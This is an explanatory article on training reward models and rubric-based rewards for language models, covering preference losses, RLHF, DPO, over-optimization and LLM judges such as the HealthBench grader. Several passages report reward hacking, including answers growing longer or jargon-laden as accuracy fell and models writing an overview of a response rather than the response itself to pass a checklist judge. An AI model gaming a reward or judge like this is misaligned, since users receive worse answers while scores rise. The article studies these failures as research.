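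### Ties and "much better"

A plain choice between two answers cannot record a tie. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues treated a tie as half a vote for each answer. If the answers have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, the loss is 0.371 when the first is preferred and 1.171 when the second is, so the loss for a tie is their average, 0.771. The loss for a tie is lowest when the rewards are equal, so training on ties pulls the rewards together. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues discarded the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, because they considered these preferences too uncertain.

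A plain choice also leaves out how much better B is. The table shows three ways to include this when an annotator says B is "much better." The reward difference d is still 0.8.

| Method | Loss formula | Loss | Push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −ln σ(d) | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| Margin | −ln σ(d − 3) | 2.305 | 0.90 |
| Scaled | −3 × ln σ(d) | 1.113 | 0.93 |
| Soft label | −0.95 × ln σ(d) − 0.05 × ln σ(−d) | 0.411 | 0.26 |

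The margin method, which Meta tried for Llama 2, keeps the loss high until B's score is about 3 points above A's. Scaling counts the choice as if three annotators had made it. The soft label treats "much better" as a 95% chance that B beats A, so training stops widening the gap between their scores at 2.94 points, where the Bradley–Terry probability reaches 95%.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose numbers such as 3 and 0.95 by intuition. Their alternative divides the possible differences in reward into zones, one for each option on the annotator's scale, with a zone for ties around zero. The training process learns the borders between zones along with the rewards:

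probability of an option = σ(upper border − d) − σ(lower border − d)

If the zone for "slightly better" ran from 0.5 to 1.5, a difference of 0.8 would give that option a probability of 24%. The method matched or beat the older ones on several benchmarks, and its predictions were within one level of the annotator's choice about 85% of the time. This standard is lenient because it counts a prediction of "slightly better" as correct when the annotator chose "better."

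#### What WebGPT left out

Nakano and colleagues trained WebGPT's reward model on only the final rating from a long comparison procedure. They also merged "much better" with "better," which left three labels: better, worse or equally good.

They did try training the reward model to predict some of the other annotations as an extra task, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. This may be because the extra labels were incomplete, since annotators could usually skip the detailed steps. The steps may still have improved the final ratings by making annotators read more carefully, but this experiment could not have detected that. Collecting more comparisons helped more reliably, and doubling their number raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points.

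### Learning from scores

If annotators score each answer separately, as they did for HelpSteer, developers can use regression. The reward model predicts the score for each attribute, and the loss is the squared error:

loss = (predicted score − annotator's score)²

If an annotator gives Answer C a 3 for helpfulness and a 1 for correctness, and the model predicts 3.2 and 2.5, the squared errors are 0.04 and 2.25. Training therefore mostly adjusts the correctness prediction. A single choice between Answers B and C would not show which quality the model had misjudged.

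A regression model's predicted scores also keep the meaning of the annotators' scale. A 4 for helpfulness is a good score for any question, so a developer can use the model to select only answers above a fixed score.

Wang and colleagues used the first HelpSteer scores in a method called SteerLM, an alternative to RLHF. They trained one model to predict the scores and used it to label a large set of existing conversations. They then trained a language model to write answers that matched a given set of scores. They asked the finished model for a 4 on every HelpSteer attribute, including verbosity. In principle, a developer could get shorter answers without further training by requesting a lower verbosity score.

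The resulting model, based on Llama 2 70B, scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions. In late 2023, this was the best score for an open model trained without data from stronger models.

### Scores and comparisons on the same answers

Before HelpSteer2-Preference, no public dataset had both scores and purpose-made comparisons for the same answers, so researchers could not tell whether one kind of data was better or had just come from better annotators. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers with a known winner.

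| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with the second stage's changes extrapolated | 94.1 |

The best regression model and the best model trained only on comparisons were 0.3 points apart, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of this size. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training method uses all the information in it, including the strength of preferences.

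Combining comparisons and scores gave the best results, perhaps because comparisons capture differences that a five-point scale misses. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error on scores also lowers an upper limit on how often a model puts two answers in the wrong order, which is a reason to expect some overlap between the two methods.

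Training on annotators' written reasons did not help. Models that learned to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1 at best, while the same kind of model scored 90.0 when it learned only the choice. Wang and colleagues caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks and that the justifications were free-form.

In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, the same team stopped using the RewardBench benchmark, partly because GPT-4 had picked some of its "correct" winners. In some of its mathematics questions, the right and wrong answers also had different formatting, so a reward model could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

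### Forum votes as a free substitute

Forums such as Stack Exchange already have millions of votes on long answers. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, tested whether these votes could replace annotators' judgments of usefulness. From 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, they took pairs of answers to the same question and treated the one with more votes as more useful. The loss was:

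loss = max(0, margin − (reward of higher-voted answer − reward of lower-voted answer))

The margin was the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of votes. An answer with 100 votes had to score one point higher than an answer with 10 votes, while an answer with 20 votes had to score only 0.3 points higher than one with 10.

Votes are noisy because people vote for many reasons, see some answers before others, and tend to vote for answers that are already popular. The researchers tested their reward models on pairs of AI-written answers to difficult research questions, each pair judged by at least three annotators. The model trained only on votes agreed with the annotators 38.3% of the time, worse than a coin toss. On WebGPT's comparisons, it was right 51.1% of the time, while always picking the longer answer would have been right 56.7% of the time.

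Rosset and colleagues then added pairs of answers built to illustrate particular principles. In some pairs, only one answer drew on relevant web pages. In others, a language model had inserted believable errors into one answer. Agreement with annotators rose to 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%.

Votes may still carry information about usefulness despite the 38.3% result. The votes-only model had learned entirely from answers written by people, and it gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. Agreement rose from 34.2% to 56.5% when the researchers added the first pairs of AI-written answers, so much of the failure probably came from the lack of such answers in the training data. Votes seem to be a reasonable supplement to annotators' judgments but a poor replacement for them.

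### Three ways to use the judgments

#### Picking the best of n answers

The simplest use of a reward model requires no further training of the language model. The language model writes n answers to a question, and the user sees the one with the highest reward:

chosen answer = the y with the highest r(x, y) among y₁, …, yₙ

WebGPT's best version wrote 64 answers per question, each with its own web searches, and chose the one with the highest reward. Annotators preferred this choice to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. In 2021, they also preferred this version's answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

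The drawback is the extra computation, since the system has to write 64 answers to deliver one. It also can't deliver an answer better than the best of the 64.

#### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting

In RLHF, developers change the language model itself, so that a single attempt tends to earn a high reward. The usual objective is to maximize the average, over many questions and answers, of:

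r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes answer y to question x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The second part is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its size. Suppose Answer B has a reward of 1.2 and the model is now 20 times as likely to write it as it was at the start. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(20) = 0.3, which leaves 0.9.

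Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. The penalty also keeps the language model from giving nearly the same answer every time. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved.

In one version of the training, REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, the model writes four answers to a question, and the software compares each answer's reward, after the penalty, with the average of the other three. If these rewards are 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, the first answer is 0.53 above the average of the others, so the software makes it more likely. The second is 0.53 below the average of the others, so the software makes it less likely.

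No annotator has to read these answers. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels at this stage. Annotators preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

#### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, begins with the RLHF objective, whose ideal solution has a known form:

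π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, the ideal model starts from the original probabilities and boosts answers with high rewards. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is impractical to calculate, because it involves every possible answer. But the formula can be rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β × ln Z(x)

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels. This leaves a loss that depends only on the language model:

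loss = −ln σ(β × ln(π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)) − β × ln(π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)))

Training therefore makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. If the model is now four times as likely to write Answer B and half as likely to write Answer A, and β is 0.1, the difference in implied rewards is 0.1 × (ln 4 − ln 0.5) = 0.21. The loss falls from 0.69 at the start to 0.59. Training gives more weight to pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

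DPO is simpler than RLHF and needs less computation because the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. In the DPO paper's tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat RLHF at summarizing and at single-turn dialogue. But DPO trains the model only on pairs that annotators have already judged. If the model's answers develop a new flaw during training, those pairs may include no examples of it.

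#### How the training methods compare

Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with DPO and with two versions of RLHF. PPO, the version used for InstructGPT and WebGPT, uses a second model to estimate the expected reward. All three benchmarks use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Training | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | Arena Hard | Average answer length (characters) |
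|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO, scaled | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| RLHF with PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| RLHF with REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

REINFORCE did best on every benchmark, but its answers were 27% longer than the starting model's. Wang and colleagues cite its high score on AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, as evidence that the extra text was worthwhile. The score is reasonable evidence of the judge's preferences, but no people rated these answers. The gap between PPO and REINFORCE is much larger than the gap between DPO and PPO, so the details of the training can matter more than whether it uses a separate reward model.

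### A better reward model can give a worse result

In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, their set of 40,000 comparisons. The best ordinary reward model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, where a wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word. Another scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Both scores were about 10 points above the best in the papers that introduced the benchmarks. Reward models that wrote a critique before giving a score reached 85.5% and 78.6% when the researchers averaged 32 attempts, but even one attempt took over 100 times as much computing as an ordinary reward model.

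The team then used three ordinary reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 62.4 |
| Trained on multilingual comparisons | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| Trained on English comparisons | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Trained on HelpSteer2 data (2024) | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

With the English reward model, the score on MT Bench also rose from 8.29 to 9.24, and the score on WildBench, a set of realistic requests, rose from 52.5 to 60.0. On WildBench's requests for information and advice, the score rose from 54.8 to 62.2.

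But the multilingual reward model, which had the highest RM-Bench score, produced the smallest gain on Arena Hard. Length may explain this. The English reward model picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. The multilingual model picked correctly 78.3% of the time in that second case. If the LLM judges in the final tests also favor long answers, a reward model with the same weakness would train a model that does well on those tests. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the multilingual reward model may have been a worse guide for mostly English prompts.

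Annotators' instructions also affect what a reward model learns. A model trained only on comparisons of code picked the correct program on JudgeBench 54.8% of the time. Its annotators had considered comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas JudgeBench counts only correctness. The annotators' standard may be more useful to programmers, who have to read the code.

### When the learned score rises and quality falls

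A reward model only approximates what annotators want, so as training continues, the language model's rewards can keep rising while its answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people, which avoided paying for large numbers of human judgments. They called this model's scores the "gold" reward. The model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

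The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in gold reward followed these formulas:

- Best of n: d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. For best of n, quality peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers worked out this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

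More comparisons produced better gold scores and less over-optimization, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not raise the gold score that the model could reach at a given distance from its starting point, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

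#### Why it happens

Luck is part of the explanation. Suppose each learned reward is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary equally. Answers with very high rewards will tend to have both high quality and lucky errors, so only half of their advantage is real. This explains disappointing gains, but under these assumptions quality would still rise with the reward, though more slowly.

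A reward model's errors lower quality only if they favor particular kinds of bad answer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model can also be wrong without doing harm. If it overrates every answer by the same amount, the best answer still gets the highest score.

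In the car example, overrating Answers A, B and C by one point would not change their ranking, but overrating only tidy lists of steps by one point could make Answer C win. If several annotators missed the $75 error and chose Answer C for its layout, the reward model would be trained on examples in which the tidy answer won, with no record of the error. RLHF could then teach the language model to write confident steps whether or not the arithmetic supports them.

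*Better Call Reward* (2026) found something similar in a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. In a larger test of 320 questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong after training, and only 4 went from wrong to right. Answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The researchers could see the decline because the test questions had correct answers. For open questions about what to do, developers would need new human judgments to notice such a decline.

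#### Limiting the damage

Switching to DPO does not avoid over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods follow the same formula as reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

Developers can instead limit how far the model moves, and the right limit depends on how many comparisons they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an approximate ceiling on the improvement in true quality:

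largest gain ≈ s × √(2 × min(K, ln(p × M)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, s is how much answers vary in quality, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of K and ln(p × M) sets the ceiling. If p × M is 10,000, ln(p × M) is about 9.2, so raising K above that adds risk without raising the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only 12%. The predicted pattern closely fit experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although a large reward model was again used in place of people.

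The formula treats all comparisons as equally informative, but a developer can choose which ones to collect. After some training, the language model writes answers unlike those in the original data, and the reward model is most likely to misjudge these. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting comparisons of the newest model's answers, retraining the reward model and repeating the process, although most of their data came from earlier models. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), such retraining slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last.

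Human judgments can also determine when to stop training. For the largest WebGPT model, Nakano and colleagues had people compare answers from versions that had drifted by different amounts from the starting model, and used the results to choose a limit on drift. This method reveals a decline in quality only if annotators can see it.

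## How are written rubrics turned into rewards?

Experts or a language model write a rubric of criteria for a question, an LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted total becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. Developers can read the criteria to see which qualities are rewarded, which is hard to tell when they fit a reward model to annotators' choices instead.

### From criteria to a number

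The table applies an invented rubric to the three answers about the car. The last two criteria describe faults, so an answer loses points if it has them.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the monthly cost of both options | +5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Identifies what would change the decision | +4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Suggests a next step | +3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Contains wrong arithmetic | −6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
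| Contains padding | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Reward | | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The reward is the total divided by the most points an answer could earn, which is 12:

reward = sum of points for criteria marked as met / sum of all positive points

Many rubric projects then use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which, like REINFORCE, compares the rewards of a group of answers to the same question. It also takes into account how much those rewards vary:

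advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the three car answers were a group, the advantages would be −0.66 for A, 1.15 for B and −0.49 for C. Training would make answers like B more likely and answers like A and C less likely.

The wording of a criterion can matter as much as its weight. Answer C narrowly beats Answer A because it earns five points for giving both monthly costs, although one of them is wrong. If the criterion required correct costs, Answer C would total −3 and come last.

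*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of the formula that phrases faults as things to avoid and includes their weights in the denominator. On the car rubric, this gives 0.45 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.50 for C. GRPO would calculate the same advantages for these three answers as with the original formula, because it depends only on relative distances within the group. But a blank answer would get 0.40 for avoiding both faults, so a reward of 0.40 no longer means that the answer did anything useful.

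Judges can also give partial credit. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a judge score each criterion from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully present). In its example, criteria worth 10 and 5 points get scores of 4 and 2, and a fault worth −10 gets a 3. The result is 100 × (40 + 10 − 30) / (4 × 15), or 33.3 out of 100. The scale separates a passing mention from a full treatment, but the judge has to decide what counts as "partially present."

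### HealthBench and its judge

Much of the research on rubric rewards uses HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. It has 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria, about ten per conversation. The criteria cover things such as factual accuracy, completeness, following instructions and sending the user to urgent care when necessary. Each criterion can add up to 10 points or subtract points, and each conversation gets a score between 0 and 1, according to TechRound.

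The judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reuses the rubrics to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results. The researchers sent GPT-4.1 a separate request for each criterion, 41,180 requests in all for 3,474 summaries. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

To test the judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician judgments on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against them. F1 combines the share of the judge's "met" labels that are right with the share of criteria physicians marked as met that the judge also labels "met." Macro F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met." Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always said "met" would agree with them that often but have a macro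 F1 of only about 0.44.

GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. Agreement between physicians is a modest standard, since they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in individual strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in the physicians' labels, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case.

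Missing information was one identifiable cause of disagreement among judges. When a question lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding details to the question might therefore help judges agree, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

Physicians also agreed on clearly good or bad answers but disagreed on borderline ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that also uses rubrics, describes similar cases, in which responses were broadly plausible but left important details implicit, such as when to go to an emergency room or who should not take a drug. A yes-or-no criterion forces the judge to choose even when a response only partly meets it.

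In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests models on clinicians' own conversations with chatbots. At least three physicians reviewed each example over three phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors on the benchmark, even when they had unlimited time and internet access, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports.

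### Does training on a rubric beat training on a score?

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and evaluating it on another 1,000.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reward | 20.4% |
| LLM judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
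| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a rubric or a reference answer added about 8 points to the score, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. The weakest rubric method and scoring against a reference answer differed by 0.3 points, so Gunjal and colleagues go too far in claiming that the rubric method significantly outperformed the other.

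For the rubric methods in the table, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10, so these methods also did not add up points. In the researchers' main experiments, the single score did better overall than a weighted total, which they found could be brittle. However, a weighted total lets a developer see which criteria an answer failed.

Exact weights seem to matter less than having a broad list of criteria. In another set of runs, a full rubric led to a score of 37.2%, and a rubric with only the essential criteria led to 34.9%. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score to 38.8%.

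The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and in their main HealthBench tests, so the trained model may partly have learned what that judge accepts. Rubric training also helped on GPQA-Diamond, whose multiple-choice science questions have an answer key, but the relative gain over training on the judge's overall score was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

#### Checklists and reward models

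HealthBench criteria depend on medical knowledge, while *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) drew its criteria from users' requests. A large model wrote yes-or-no checklists for 130,000 chatbot requests and weighted each item from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two responses to each request. The large model then scored the responses on every item from 0 to 100, with each score averaged over 25 attempts. Short programs also checked items that code can verify, such as whether the text contains a certain word.

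The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the smaller model on them with DPO. The table compares the results with those from other signals. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use a broader range of requests.

| Training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
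|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a leading reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The judge was the same with and without the checklist, so the second and fourth rows are good evidence that writing out the criteria helps. But the paper's title is broader than its results. The checklist did best when users had stated their requirements. On AlpacaEval, the reward model did much better, and it still led by 4.4 points after adjustment for length. A request such as "Should I repair my car or replace it?" contains almost no explicit requirements, so a checklist drawn from its wording would miss most of what makes Answer B useful.

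#### A small model trained on quality ratings

Checking every item is also slow. Grading the responses for the checklist experiment took about four days on eight high-end processors. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, present a cheaper option that needs no rubric. PrefBERT, a model with only 150 million parameters, learned from 19,000 answers with quality ratings from 1 to 5. It reads a reference answer and a new answer, then predicts the rating on a scale from 0 to 1:

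target = (rating − 1) / 4

A rating of 4 becomes 0.75. The predicted score then serves as the reward in GRPO.

Li and colleagues used PrefBERT to train a 3-billion-parameter model and compared it with the same model trained using a larger, general reward model. Four of the researchers then rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

| Model | Average words | GPT-4's average rating | People's average rating |
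|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| Trained with PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Trained with the general reward model | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |

The general reward model had taught the language model to write as much as it could, and by step 60 of training its answers had reached the maximum length. GPT-4 rated these answers as highly as PrefBERT's, but people liked them less than the starting model's. (The 3.36 is probably a misprint, because PrefBERT's ratings on the three sets of prompts were all between 3.5 and 3.6.)

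An earlier draft of the paper, Liang, Li and colleagues' *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compares scores for two answers to a request for a 66-word petition to save a television series. The general reward model scored a 688-word answer higher than a 58-word answer, at 0.37 and 0.22. PrefBERT scored the long answer 0.45 and the short one 0.82, in line with human ratings of 1 and 4.

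The drawback is that PrefBERT needs a reference answer for every question.

### Who should write the criteria?

In Gunjal and colleagues' table, rubrics written by physicians did slightly worse than rubrics written by a model given a reference answer. This is surprising because physicians also wrote the test's rubrics. The result suggests that a model can turn expert knowledge into criteria if the reference answer already contains it. Without a reference answer, the model's rubrics led to a score about 4 points lower. RubricBench, whose annotators wrote rubrics before seeing any answers, found a substantial gap between expert and model rubrics.

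A rubric based on a reference answer can inherit the answer's mistakes. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 for safety, so one of the rubric's two essential criteria is that the response recommends about 150. If that figure were wrong, training would still reward responses for repeating it.

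Models seem to be worse at anticipating mistakes. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, removing the criteria about mistakes did not affect the score. They suspect that predicting common mistakes takes human intuition and expertise, but the wording of the criteria may also have contributed. Their formula gives credit for avoiding a mistake, yet many of the published criteria begin with "Does not mention." Read literally, such a criterion would reward an answer for leaving out a warning.

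Viswanathan and colleagues addressed this by having small models write responses of varying quality, then showing them to a larger model, which wrote a checklist of the ways they could fail. Training on these checklists raised the FollowBench score to 75.3, compared with 72.8 for checklists written from the request alone. On InFoBench, the two kinds of checklist did equally well.

#### Criteria that three models agree on

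In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to filter out bad criteria by using agreement between models. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 20 to 30 criteria per question. A fourth model removed errors and grouped criteria with the same meaning, and the researchers kept only those that all of the first three models had proposed. Each question had at most ten of these, plus two general criteria on factual correctness and appropriateness.

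Two medical experts then audited 272 criteria for 17 questions without knowing where they came from. Both judged 99.3% of the agreed criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. The two sets did not clearly differ on medical validity, overlap between criteria, or whether each criterion tested only one thing. The audit supports the filtering, but the experts did not record what was missing from the lists, and requiring unanimity discards any good criterion that only one model generated.

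The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on 5,166 questions. Each step in the table adds to the one before.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.3 | 87.3 |
| Criteria from a single model | 23.6 to 26.0 | 80.6 to 82.8 |
| Criteria that three models agree on | 32.7 | 45.3 |
| Adding a penalty for wrong claims | 36.4 | 44.4 |
| Adding comparisons to break ties | 39.0 | 74.7 |

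HealthBench-Hard is a set of difficult HealthBench conversations. GPT-4.1 judged the test responses, while a different model was the judge in training, so the gain is not specific to the training judge. But the score on IFEval, which measures whether a model follows instructions such as using a particular format, fell by almost half before the last step. Nine in ten training questions were medical, so few of the rubrics would have penalized a model for ignoring a required format.

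The gains were also mostly limited to tests with rubrics. The fully trained model gained 33 points on HealthBench-Hard, while its scores on five medical tests with answer keys changed by between −4.6 and +3.5 points. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the training on a larger model, its HealthBench-Hard score rose from 9.5 to 33.2, but its scores on three of the five other tests fell. The training apparently taught the models to include what physicians want to see in an answer, but added little medical knowledge. The answers can still be more useful, for example if they now include a warning that the model could have given before but left out.

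The same gap could arise with the car rubric. It has no criterion for whether the user can afford the replacement, so an answer could recommend paying the $9,000 with a ruinous loan and still earn all 12 points.

### How reliable are LLM judges on long answers?

A good rubric helps little if the judge applies it badly. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight LLM judges on research reports, scientific surveys, stories and other texts averaging 9,250 tokens. They compared the judges' decisions with experts' decisions, or with a known answer where one existed.

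The most accurate judge, Qwen3-Max with a reference answer, was right 67% of the time, and the average over all judges and settings was 56%. Guessing between two texts would be right about half the time, and less often when a tie is possible. The average counts refusals and texts too long for the judge as errors. Even so, a reward this noisy would be a poor basis for training. Newer models may do better.

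Rubrics raised the judges' average accuracy from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports, but lowered it on medical reviews and on the content of scientific surveys. Combining a rubric with a reference answer did slightly worse than using the reference answer alone. The judges used the rubrics to guide an overall verdict, so the results do not show how well they would mark single criteria.

Accuracy fell with length in three of the six datasets but not in the others. The researchers also describe a judge rewarding broad coverage when the response barely addressed the question, as a hurried annotator might with Answer A. Someone had asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of its molecules is uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on general methods, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max, the judge, gave it 9.26, while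 the human score was 5.87.

Some judges' verdicts also depended heavily on the order of the texts. When Chen and colleagues swapped two pieces of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini's preference between them changed in 79% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6's in 11%. A simple fix is to run each comparison in both orders and discard contradictory results, though this requires twice as many judgments.

Judges can miss errors even when a criterion covers them. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, one criterion for a physics question required the correct answer, 2.14 units per hour. One response gave that answer, while the other reached the right number but mistook it for a rate per second and multiplied by 3,600, ending at about 7,690. The judge marked all seven criteria as correct for both responses. When the same model compared the responses directly, it chose the correct one regardless of which came first.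 This single example suggests that direct comparison can catch errors missed when grading by criteria.

Code is more reliable for this kind of error. A program could check that $9,000 over 72 months is $125 a month, and Answer C's $75 would fail every time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes work in which training on both automatic checks and rubrics did better than training on either alone. In Viswanathan and colleagues' tests, combining an LLM judge with code led to a FollowBench score of 75.3, compared with 73.8 for the judge alone and 73.6 for code alone. However, a version of the model without earlier instruction training did better without the code.

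### Meeting the criteria without helping

A model can also earn points in ways a rubric's writers did not intend. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. For the car question, a model might write that it will compare monthly costs, explain what would change the decision and suggest a next step, without doing any of these. A lenient judge could still mark all three criteria as met.

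To fix this, the researchers added one item, with the maximum weight, to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly, without off-topic information, and to suit the context. This is sensible, but because every checklist had the item, the published results do not show how much it helped. A general item also cannot replace specific ones. Gunjal and colleagues' model did worse with the same few general criteria for every question, including whether the response was concise and met the user's practical needs, than with rubrics written for each question.

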